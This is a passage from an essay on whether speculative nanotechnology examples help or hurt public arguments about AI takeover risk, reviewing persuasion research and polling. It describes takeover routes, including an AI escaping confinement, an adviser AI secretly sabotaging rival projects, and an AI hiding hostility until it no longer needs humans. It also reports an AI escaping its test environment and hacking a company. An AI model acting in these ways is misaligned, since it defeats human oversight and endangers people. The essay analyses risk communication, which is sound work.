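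In a LessWrong thread about *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a commenter objected that Sotala had left out many things that must also hold. Sotala's summary table from 2018 partly supports this, because a scenario needs an entry from every row, though any entry in the row will do. One row lists where an AI's power might come from, such as an intelligence explosion (an AI repeatedly improving its own design) or skill in biowarfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. Another lists ways for it to gain autonomy. It might escape, its owners might release it for profit, or it might stay officially confined while everyone follows its advice. Some rows rule nothing out, such as the one that offers a choice between a single AI and several. The row on autonomy is harder to satisfy, and so is the assumption behind the whole table that the AI has goals its makers don't share.

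### Why the routes are rarely independent

The figure of 0.67 depended on the five routes being independent. Real routes share conditions, since each requires somebody to build a capable enough AI, the AI to have a motive to act against people, and people to fail to stop it.

Suppose all five routes depend on one shared condition with a probability of 0.4. If it holds, each route succeeds with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Each route alone still has a 0.2 chance, as before, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 0.39, and adding more routes can never raise it above 0.4. Listing twenty ways for an AI to win therefore adds little to the estimated risk if all twenty depend on the same unlikely condition.

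Nanotechnology matters even less in this version, since removing it lowers the total only from 0.39 to 0.38. But if a critic persuades the listener to halve the probability of the shared condition, from 0.4 to 0.2, the total also halves, to 0.19.

This suggests that the most important point in titotal's post for AI risk is that experiments are slow. That is a problem for every route that needs new physical science, while sticky tools are a problem only for the diamond technology. A superintelligence trying to develop a new pathogen or a new kind of robot might face the same delays. It would have less trouble with cyberattacks, which it could rehearse on a computer, so slow experiments make several routes less likely without ruling them all out.

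Dependence between the routes can also make things worse for humanity. Sotala counted four ways AIs might gain a decisive advantage, and pointed out that an AI that had built up power gradually could later discover how to make itself far more powerful. One success would then make another more likely. An AI that learns nanotechnology is impossible can also put its effort into something else, so the listener should shift some of the probability they had assigned to a takeover by nanotechnology to other methods. Kokotajlo similarly said that if a million superintelligences needed ten years or more to develop nanotechnology, they would probably have better ways of taking over.

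### Which conclusions need nanotechnology

One reader complained that the evidence in titotal's post was mostly irrelevant to AI risk. titotal answered that the post had investigated only one method that Yudkowsky proposed, and had never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole. Other commenters then argued over whether nanotechnology was "load-bearing", meaning that the argument depended on it. One thought it was load-bearing for the story in which AI kills everyone with no warning and no visible preparation. Others said that the possibility of an AI takeover did not depend on it, and that Yudkowsky had often said so himself. These positions are compatible, because the first is about that particular story and the second is about AI takeover by any means.

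| Conclusion | What it needs | Effect if molecular nanotechnology is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| An AI could kill ten million people or more | One dangerous skill, such as biological warfare | None |
| AI could permanently take control from humans | Money, weapons, or human dependence on AI | Small: one route closes |
| AI could keep itself running without human industry | Its own supply of chips, power and repairs | Large for a quick break with humans, small for a slow one |
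| AI could kill everyone at once, without warning | A weapon made quickly and in secret, and usually independence from human industry as well | Very large: engineered organisms are the main substitute |

The first row comes from Sotala, who coined the term "major strategic advantage" for an AI strong enough to pose a catastrophic risk, which he defined as one that could cause at least ten million deaths. He pointed out that this need not take superintelligence, since a person of ordinary intelligence who controlled a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* adds that such dangerous skills could appear anywhere between today's narrow AI and full superintelligence.

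The second row matters most for existential risk, which includes permanent loss of control as well as extinction. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google lets an AI adviser guide its strategy and grows too powerful for society to stop, while code that the adviser wrote secretly sabotages rival AI projects. None of this requires new physics. titotal made a similar point when Kokotajlo imagined superintelligences with an obedient nation of human servants, asking why AIs that could control people well enough to keep such a project secret would need nanotechnology. An AI that met the conditions for developing the technology might already have most of what it needed to take over.

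The third row is less obvious. An AI runs on chips, and making chips currently takes factories, power stations and suppliers in many countries, all of which need people. An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working. A capable enough AI would presumably see this and would not turn on humans openly until it could manage without them. Self-replicating nanofactories would let it manage without humans almost at once, since they could make new computing hardware from common materials. Without nanofactories, the AI would have to wait until robots could run the mines and factories, or keep some humans working for it. AI could still end up in charge, but it would take longer and people would see much of it happen.

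Sudden extinction, the last row, would require more than a working nanofactory. The AI would also have to get the technology well before anyone else did. If nanotechnology arrived gradually, many companies and governments would have early versions, and some would be working on defences. So the claim about sudden extinction would be far from established even if nanotechnology were proved possible, though a proof that it is impossible would badly weaken the claim.

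A speaker who can drop nanotechnology when arguing that AI is dangerous may still need it as a premise when arguing for an immediate pause, because the case for a pause can depend on how fast AI gains power. If AI could go from harmless to unstoppable within weeks, governments would have to act before seeing any clear sign of danger, and a pause on development might be the only measure that could work. If AI gains power over years, legislators can respond as they learn more, as long as AI has not become persuasive enough to talk them out of it.

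### "Are you prepared to bet the species on that?"

The defender in *For FAI* recommended this question as a reply to people who doubt nanotechnology, and as a point about stakes it can be fair. Imagine a critic who is 95% sure that nanotechnology is impossible and concludes that AI is safe. Even in the necessary-step case, where everything depends on the technology, the remaining 5% leaves a risk of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, or one in forty. That is very high for the death of everyone, and being 95% sure of a point in chemistry is not a good enough reason to ignore it. More generally, a precaution is worth taking if

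p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, r is the share of that risk the precaution would remove, L is the loss and C is the cost of the precaution. When L is the whole species, p can be small and the precaution still worthwhile.

But the speaker still has to supply p and r. The question about betting the species supplies neither, and listeners can easily mistake it for a reason to believe that nanotechnology is likely. If the critic has only said "I see no good evidence that this can be built", a speaker who responds with the question is shifting the burden of proof onto someone who made no claim and would have to prove a negative. As titotal wrote in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a technology isn't inevitable just because nobody has proved it impossible. Anyone could ask the same question about the spinning hard drive that writes femtotech, or about many other inventions,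 and nobody can take precautions against them all.

It also matters who is objecting. A company that wants to build a superintelligence already has the burden of showing that its plans are safe, so if it says they are safe because nanotechnology is impossible, it ought to defend that claim. A materials scientist who doubts a paragraph about protein folding has proposed nothing dangerous, and can still support every precaution the speaker has in mind. leplen was in roughly that position.

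The defender also said that it doesn't matter whether nanotechnology is possible. If so, nobody who doubts it is betting humanity's survival on that doubt. In the example with five independent routes, the risk is still 0.59 even if the critic is completely right about nanotechnology. The speaker would do better to ask whether the critic would bet that every route is closed, and then name the other routes.

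## Do concrete scenarios make people take AI risk more seriously?

In *For FAI*, leplen and the defender of the nanotechnology example both guessed how listeners would react. But psychologists had been running relevant experiments since the 1970s, and since 2016 bloggers, academics and campaign groups have tested messages about AI risk directly.

### Details that help a story and details that hurt it

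In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman surveyed 115 people at an international forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. As with leplen's burdensome details, adding an event cannot make a scenario more probable, so the participants' average estimates were in the wrong order. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) named this mistake the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*.

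A suspension of relations is hard to believe in when nothing seems to cause it, and the invasion supplies a cause. The claim that AI will kill everyone is hard to believe for the same reason if a listener can't see how a program could hurt anybody, and nanobots would supply a way. So the defender had some reason to expect that certain listeners would find the story with nanobots more likely than the claim alone.

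The best-known experiment in the same paper also shows when added detail won't help. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and 88 undergraduates ranked statements about her by probability. Of these students, 85% ranked "feminist" above "feminist bank teller", and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". Adding "feminist" to "bank teller" made the description more believable to them, which is the mistake people remember, but adding "bank teller" to "feminist" rightly made it less believable. An added detail helps only if the listener finds it easier to believe than the claim it is attached to, and leplen found the nanobots harder to believe.

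Experiments on imagination support the same conclusion. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and they then thought the victory they had imagined was more likely (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*). This result favours vivid stories in general, but *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) found that the effect depends on what people are asked to imagine. Students were told about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease. Students who tried to imagine the obscure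 symptoms thought it less likely than students who had only read the list. A machine that places atoms one by one is probably more like the obscure symptoms than the familiar ones, at least for someone who has never seen a film about nanobots.

According to support theory, which Tversky and Koehler set out in 1994, people judge an event more likely when it is split into specific cases. Stanford undergraduates estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States come from natural causes. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, their figures added up to 73%. Naming cases brings to mind possibilities that people would otherwise overlook. Saying that an AI could win through cyberattacks, a pandemic, bribery or some other means should therefore lead listeners to give a higher probability than saying only that it could win.

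The choice of example matters here too. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "disease", though the two phrases mean the same thing. Apparently the unusual examples drew attention away from the common killers. Mentioning "nanobots, or something like that" might likewise make an AI disaster seem less probable to someone who would otherwise have thought of hacked power stations.

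Whole stories do persuade, but modestly. Braddock and Dillard (2016) pooled experiments on narrative persuasion and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agree with it, across 37 tests and more than 7,000 people. That accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's beliefs. The correlation for attitudes was 0.19. Zebregs and colleagues (2015) pooled studies that compared stories with statistics and found that statistics had the stronger effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had the stronger effect on what people intended to do.

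Stories persuade partly because absorbed readers check less. Green and Brock (2000) asked people to circle any "false notes" in a story they had just read, and the more absorbed readers circled fewer. A materials scientist will probably question a sentence about an AI that solves protein folding and uses the results to build a factory, but most readers will not.

### Early tests, 2016 to 2024

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016) was an early test of whether actual writing about AI risk persuades readers. The blogger Scott Alexander assigned each participating reader one of five essays, based on the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth was a placebo about whether the universe is a simulation. He removed the authors' names, and 70% of participants said they finished their essay.

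Alexander reported in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* that reading an essay about AI risk raised concern by an average of 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The four essays tested varied in length, tone and emphasis, but their effects did not differ significantly, and all four raised concern more than the placebo did. About two thirds of the gain remained a month later.

That is unusually good evidence on persistence, but it has weaknesses. A commenter pointed out that readers could tell an AI essay from a placebo and might have raised their answers out of politeness. By another commenter's count, 3,627 people took the first survey and 2,347 took the follow-up, so about 35% dropped out. The sample also included few newcomers, since only about 2% of the blog's readers had never heard of the debate.

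Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument. Before reading the essays, people rated the chance that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans at 6.8 out of 10. They gave 5.7 to human-level AI arriving before 2100, and 4.8 to human-level AI becoming superintelligent within a year. The nanotechnology story is supposed to explain how an AI could win, but these readers already found that more likely than the steps about when AI would arrive and how fast it would improve. After they read the essays, their rating for a superintelligence defeating humans rose by only 0.3. Perhaps the essays would have changed the minds of a less prepared audience more.

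Nathan Young and a colleague at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, tested arguments about AI risk on members of the American public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024) describes their four small polls, which had about 570 participants in total. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or largely disempower it, read one short argument, and estimated again. The polls used eleven arguments, including a control that said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

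In the main poll of 500 people, 65% didn't change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average. The music argument was third from the bottom at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. So participants calling an argument compelling is poor evidence that it changed their minds, or even that it was relevant.

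In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. When Young and his co-author removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. Forty people is a small sample, and they call the whole project scrappy. Still, if one paragraph of objections can reverse an argument's effect, the reaction of an audience that hears only the nanobot story will overstate how well the story does in public debate, where people also hear objections.

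The arguments that raised estimates most were about human processes getting out of control, namely people with bad aims, catastrophic tools, and the speed of change. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent did less well, and the argument from expert opinion came last. In AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, one of the agent arguments is that competent AI systems with the wrong goals will "gain the power to achieve their goals", with no technology named. Since the arguments differed in nearly everything else, nobody can tell whether naming a technology would have helped.

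Noah Wilson's pilot instead used an analogy that requires no new physics, an example by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra about a young business person. People spent about three minutes on an explainer of superintelligence that included it. Afterwards, Wilson reports, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were more supportive of federal regulation. The share of people who became more concerned can't be compared directly with Alexander's half a point, and the result for the music argument is a reason not to take such answers at face value.

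*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* (Ward and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing concreteness. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or an AI-designed chemical weapon. Half of the stories followed a single victim, and half gave statistics about the scale of the problem. All of them raised concern, but the single-victim stories raised it slightly more, by 0.06 on the researchers' measure (standard error 0.03).

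According to their analysis, vividness explained the whole difference. (The researchers wrote in one caption that readers found the single-victim stories less vivid, but this looks like a slip, since the explanation only works if readers found them more vivid.) But the researchers measured vividness without varying it separately from the victim, so something else about a single victim could have raised both vividness and concern.

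The wider literature is also less settled than their advice to use victims implies. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, started from the common belief that people will spend more to save a known person than a statistical one. But Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, found no difference in effectiveness between charity appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

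The most compelling story in the set described someone killed by an AI-designed nerve agent. It was the only invented story, and the others came from news reports, so people can respond to a catastrophe that hasn't happened. But nerve agents already exist, and the only speculative part was that an AI designed this one.

Ward and colleagues also criticised a well-known AI safety example in which someone asks an AI to copy a strawberry exactly, down to the level of its cells. They thought readers would struggle to see the danger, and suggested an example about AIs that earn money and rent more computers. They tested neither example. One reader replied under *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* that the strawberry was never meant to cause concern, only to illustrate a technical problem deep into a conversation. Another wrote, in the discussion on LessWrong, that overly specific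 scenarios seem to backfire. leplen made the same complaint, and neither of them offered data.

### Headlines, rankings and a real incident

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the three largest experiments so far. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people, mostly American and some British, between February and June 2024. One group read five news headlines with opening lines about AI threatening humanity's existence. Other groups read about harms that AI already causes, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the *New York Times*.

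The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Both results remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses tested. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points and was not significant after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up, so the effect may have been short-lived.

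Regardless of which headlines they read, people thought AI was more likely to cause everyday harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than existential ones. They expected both kinds of harm to be about equally serious if they happened. Headlines about catastrophe changed people's views of catastrophic risk but did not convince them that it should be their main worry.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would get people to act. The group behind the study was led by the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to push for AI regulation. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn at random from a pool of 18. In each set, people picked the messages most and least likely to make them do something such as signing a petition. Messages about existential risk ranked last of six themes.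 Those about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well.

The paper argues that extinction is too remote from anyone's experience, and gives swarms of nanomachines taking people apart as an example. But it reports no test of a message about nanomachines, and it describes its psychological explanation as only an inference from other fields. Its method also ranks the six themes against each other, so one has to come last even if all six are persuasive. A message about extinction could rank below one about children and still leave people more worried than no message would.

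The same paper has two smaller results about concreteness. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which people already understand, did better than messages about existential risk, though both involve enormous numbers of deaths. A very short story about an AI therapist who made the narrator doubt what was real did so badly that it lowered the average for mental health messages. That result is hard to reconcile with the general advice to be vivid, since the story had a character and a plot.

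A real event later gave campaigners an alternative to hypothetical scenarios. The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The first script supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

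Between the rounds, details emerged of how OpenAI's AI had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the incident and reports "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the hack, and many were horrified. Threats that had sounded like fearmongering in the first round now seemed plausible.

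Engagious gives no figures, and the new script also differed in other ways. It acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, and it said that AI is dehumanizing instead of saying that it makes people dumber. The participants may also have differed between rounds. So the incident might have mattered less than it was credited with. But the executives' poor showing is consistent with the AI Impacts polls, where expert opinion was the weakest argument.

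Participants in the second round started to mention *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*, but the message still worked. Sounding like science fiction may therefore not be enough to make a warning fail. The comparison may do little harm once listeners accept that something real has happened, but someone warning about nanotechnology has no such event to point to.

### What the public believes now

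Many defences of the nanotechnology example date from a time when most people had never thought about superintelligence. By March 2026, 69% of 6,594 Americans told Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, that superintelligent AI would be harmful, while 17% said it would be beneficial and 57% said AI was advancing too fast. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports a January poll in battleground Senate races in which 55% of voters were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its growth. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research surveyed in April preferred stricter rules, even if the United States might lose its lead over China.

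Pollsters rarely repeat the same question, so it is harder to say how much of this is new. In July 2023, 70% of American voters already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But people clearly care more about AI, relative to other issues, than they used to. AI ranked only 30th of 40 issues in Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), but it was rising faster than any other issue the firm tracked.

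*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, criticizes Blue Rose for leading with the 69%, which answers a science-fiction hypothetical, and burying the finding that Americans are almost evenly split between optimism (44%) and pessimism (41%) about AI. It also objects that Blue Rose tested a political advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, for which ITIF saw no credible basis. The first objection is only partly fair, because people can be optimistic about AI in general and still expect a superintelligence to do harm, and the 69% and 44% figures together imply that many do.

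The trend matters more to the teaching-aid defence than any single poll. If most lay people already say that superintelligence would be harmful, fewer of them need a story to show them how it could kill everyone. They may still doubt that it should be a high priority, and in the one large ranking test, existential messages did worst at moving people to act.

### Lay listeners, AI researchers and chemists

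The defender in *For FAI* rested the case on lay audiences, and there is some evidence that newcomers are easier to move. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's research institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about his book with Yudkowsky, followed by a longer conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him. Before and after, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers of 89 people:

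| Self-reported familiarity | People | Average change (percentage points) | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert | 10 | −4 | 0% | 20% |

The average for everyone rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The drop among experts comes from two people out of ten, which could easily be chance. There was no control group, the speaker co-wrote the study, and people who attend a talk on this subject clearly differ from the public, given their starting average. In Alexander's experiment, readers with little familiarity gained 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for everyone, a gap he didn't consider meaningful. Newcomers may move further simply because the argument is new to them, so a larger shift doesn't show that they would accept a weak example.

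Machine-learning researchers seem to want something different. In a pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) showed introductory readings to randomly chosen authors from three leading machine-learning conferences. These researchers preferred material written for people like them, usually by other machine-learning researchers, and they liked technical writing better than philosophical writing. Each reading received 28 to 30 ratings.

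A commenter on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* was surprised at how unpopular Cotra's writing had been. Wilson's lay readers had apparently responded well to an explainer built on one of Cotra's examples. This only hints that what works with one audience can fail with the other, because the two pilots used different measures and may have used different pieces.

Some specialists also dislike vivid scenarios, however persuasive, because the risks that are easiest to talk about aren't necessarily the greatest. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), a scholar from the arts and humanities made this point about books on superintelligence, while praising their "wonderful stories".

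But AI researchers are the wrong experts for part of the question, since leplen's doubts were about the chemistry. A machine-learning researcher may know no more about mechanosynthesis than a layperson, and so may accept the nanobots while rejecting the account of how an AI gets its goals. A chemist might do the opposite. None of these studies reports separate results for chemists or materials scientists, so there is the least evidence about the audience leplen worried about.

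### The experiment nobody seems to have run

None of the tests above varied only the presence of a speculative technology:

| Test | What differed | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | Four whole essays on AI risk and an unrelated one | One month later |
| Young and his co-author | Ten arguments and a control about music | Straight after reading |
| Ward and colleagues | One victim or statistics | Straight after reading |
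| Hoes and Gilardi | Existential headlines, everyday harms, benefits or nothing | Same survey |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Eighteen messages on six themes | Same survey |
| Kestin and Soares | Nothing: everyone attended the same event | Same evening |
| Engagious | Executives' warnings, then a real incident, plus other edits | Same session |

The missing experiment would be simple. Researchers would write one short warning about a superintelligence that deceives its makers and gathers resources until it can remove humans from power, and randomly assign readers to one of three versions that differ in a single passage. In the first, the AI wins with self-copying machines that it designed atom by atom. In the second, it uses a method people already know about, such as an engineered virus. The third doesn't specify how the AI wins.

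The passages should be equally long, or readers will find the version without a method less persuasive just because it is shorter. They should also lead to the same outcome at the same speed. If leplen's own alternative, an AI that rigs elections and manipulates officials, ended in a slow loss of control while the nanobots killed everyone in an afternoon, readers would be reacting to the ending instead of the method. Writing several versions of each passage would also help, since one badly written nanobot paragraph could otherwise determine the result.

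Readers who aren't told how the AI wins may imagine a method themselves, perhaps from *The Terminator*, so the researchers should ask everyone what method they pictured and how believable it was. The older psychology research predicts that the nanotechnology passage will make readers take the risk more seriously if they find the technology more believable than an unexplained takeover, and less seriously if they find it less believable. If the two groups are about the same size, the average effect could be zero even though the passage changes many readers' views.

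If the survey asked only about AI, it would miss readers who, like leplen, still believe in the danger but won't share the literature. So it also needs to ask whether readers trust the writer and give them an actual choice, such as whether to open a longer article or send it to a friend. Half of the readers could later see a critique debunking the example, to test how they respond.

If the nanotechnology version is less persuasive than the version with no method, the example has backfired. If it does better than that version but worse than the virus version, a concrete method helps, but making it speculative loses some of the benefit. Someone defending the nanotechnology example needs it to do better than both, or at least better than naming no method where no familiar method would work.

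The effect is likely to be small, which may explain why nobody has stumbled on it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions at the usual 5% level, each group needs roughly

n = 15.7 / d²

readers, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the answers. If answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2.5, a difference of a quarter of a point (half of what a whole essay achieved in 2016) gives d = 0.1. That takes 1,570 readers per version, or about 4,700 in all. Allowing for the 35% who disappeared before Alexander's one-month follow-up brings the total to around 7,300. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that across their three studies, so an ordinary online panel could supply the lay readers.

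Specialists are much harder to find. With 100 chemists per version, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, or a full point on the same scale. That might be enough, because the difference among chemists should be large if many specialists share leplen's reaction.

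## What happens to the speaker's credibility when the example is refuted?

Suppose a speaker tells the nanotechnology story, and a chemist in the audience gives good reasons why the machines wouldn't work. Some listeners may reject the conclusion along with the example. That is a logical mistake unless the argument depended on the technology, but it is an easy one to make for someone who asked how a computer program could kill anybody and was told only about nanobots. Others may decide that the speaker is careless and start to doubt the rest of the talk.

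Listeners who do neither may still find the case weaker than before, because people often average the strength of arguments instead of adding it up. Some of the audience will have left before the chemist speaks because they found the opening silly, and they will miss any better arguments that came later.

Averaging has the best experimental support. In 1981 Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described the dilution effect, in which people draw weaker conclusions from an informative fact when irrelevant facts accompany it. In a later experiment by Zukier, students expected better grades from someone described only as studying 31 hours a week than from someone who also had a brother and two sisters and visited his grandparents every three months. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) likewise found that people judged a drug less dangerous when its advertisement listed trivial side effects along with the serious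 ones.

Speakers don't seem to expect this dilution. Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) asked some people to choose the harsher penalty for littering, and most chose a $750 fine plus two hours of community service over the fine alone. But when each person saw only one penalty, people rated the fine alone as harsher. The defender in *For FAI* who said that the nanotechnology example could do no harm reasoned like the people who chose between the penalties. Still, the weak items in these experiments were trivial, and nobody had refuted them. A listener who believes in the nanobots won't find them trivial, so dilution matters only for people who already consider them a weak point.

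### How far one error should lower trust

Bayes' theorem gives a rough size for the loss of trust. The numbers here are invented. A listener is 70% sure that a speaker is careful. Careful speakers make an error like this one 10% of the time, and careless speakers 50% of the time. After the error, the probability that the speaker is careful is

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.32.

When a failed guess at the AI's method counted only as evidence about AI, it lowered the listener's confidence by about two percentage points. When it also counts as evidence about how careful the speaker is, it lowers the listener's trust in the speaker by 38 points, which also weakens the speaker's claims that have nothing to do with chemistry. Suppose the speaker also explains how companies train AI systems, and the listener can't check the explanation. If careful speakers get such things right 90% of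 the time and careless ones 50%, the listener's confidence in the explanation should fall from 78% to 63% after the error.

The listener's initial trust in the speaker matters a great deal. A listener who was 95% sure that the speaker was careful should still be 79% sure after the same error, while one who started at 40% should drop to 12%. leplen had read the Sequences before he came across the nanobot example. Most newcomers haven't, and they start with the least trust in the speaker, even though they are the people the example is supposed to persuade.

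The chemist can damage the speaker's credibility without winning the argument. If the objection leaves the listener thinking there is a 50% chance that the speaker got the physics wrong, the listener should average 0.32, the answer for a speaker who made the error, and 0.81, the answer for one who didn't. That gives 0.56, down from 0.7, which supports leplen's claim that even a merely controversial example is a problem.

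Most of this depends on how much more often careless speakers make such errors than careful ones. Here the ratio is five to one. If careful speakers make such errors nearly as often, an error is poor evidence of carelessness, and several of the disputes about Yudkowsky depend on whether they do.

### Reports from people who stopped listening

The evidence that speakers lose credibility this way in arguments about AI comes from personal testimony. In one LessWrong discussion, a commenter asked Yudkowsky how confident he was that his kind of nanotechnology was physically possible. The commenter had assumed that he used the word for any powerful technology beyond current understanding. Yudkowsky answered that people who hadn't grown up reading Drexler maybe needed an introduction to the work. The commenter agreed and reported seeing several social media posts in which AI sceptics gave Yudkowsky's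 "crazy leaps of faith about nanotech" as a key reason for rejecting the whole argument.

That is the outcome leplen predicted, but the reason people give for a belief isn't always its cause. Someone who already thinks AI risk is nonsense will naturally quote the strangest thing its defenders have written. Some of these sceptics, though nobody knows how many, would have picked a different target without the nanobots.

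José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, argued more generally on the Effective Altruism Forum that an argument's premises should be more plausible than its conclusions. He wrote that many people stop listening when they hear about nanotechnology or an AI that suddenly and vastly improves itself, and he didn't think a reading list would regain their attention. Most people dismiss homeopathy without reading the homeopathic literature because they have no reason to expect it to change their minds, and a sceptic told to read *Nanosystems* is in the same position.

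The person he was talking to agreed with the principle but had rarely seen people who work on AI safety use such arguments on outsiders. If that experience is typical, the damage may be smaller than the complaints suggest. But Yudkowsky brought up a version of the example in the Q&A after a TED talk, which matters because a prominent speaker can reach more newcomers than many cautious speakers do.

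### "Diamondoid bacteria" and "static cling"

Two of the disputes are more about wording than whether the machines could work. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal traced the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to a September 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky. Google Scholar had no matches for it, and the few results elsewhere came from Yudkowsky or people quoting him. titotal expected readers to take the phrase for a real scientific term, look it up, find nothing and conclude that Yudkowsky was making things up. Émile Torres, a critic of the movement around AI risk, had already called the phrase "patently ridiculous" and cited it as a reason to dismiss the subject.

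Yudkowsky replied that he had mostly switched to "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people panic that there was no known way to build diamond lattices. titotal thought the new phrase was worse. Ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, which are strong bonds in which atoms share electrons.

In a follow-up post, titotal collected statements from about fifteen years in which Yudkowsky contrasted covalent bonds with the weak forces that he said hold proteins together, which he sometimes called "static cling". In fact, each protein is a chain with covalent bonds along its whole length, and a mixture of forces, many of them weaker, folds it into shape. titotal called such mistakes a "gullibility filter" because they drive away people who know chemistry or who check, and keep people who accept any scientific-sounding sentence. A movement that recruits this way would lose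 the members most likely to catch its next mistake.

Yudkowsky defended the simplification at length, arguing that a material is only as strong as its weakest link, so steel beams joined with Scotch tape are only as strong as the tape. Most of his audience had no idea why anyone would expect tiny machines to be tougher than flesh, and "static cling" gave them a physical reason. His one qualm was that bone is weaker than diamond mainly because bone has an irregular structure and fault lines.

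titotal had never denied that diamond is stronger than protein. The objection was to false sentences, and titotal offered true ones that were almost as short: proteins are long chains pinned into shape by various forces, some of them weak, whereas Drexler's machines could be dense crystals with no weak links. Yudkowsky doubted that titotal could write an explanation that would work for a general audience. But the accurate version takes only a few seconds longer to read, which is a small price for not losing the chemists.

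The specialists who commented did not all react as titotal had predicted. A protein engineer called the static-cling description obviously wrong factually, but liked it as an analogy and had never thought Yudkowsky was denying that proteins contain covalent bonds. An organic chemist broadly agreed with titotal but corrected some of the post's chemistry, and titotal added the corrections. So a loose description does not put off every expert, and an expert who already knows what the speaker means may forgive inaccuracies.

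Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether it would help if Yudkowsky said "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing" instead. titotal called this vastly preferable, because it would state what Yudkowsky believed without borrowing a technical term. The vaguer phrase is less vivid, but it doesn't name a specific technology that readers can look up and find doesn't exist.

### A forecast from 1999

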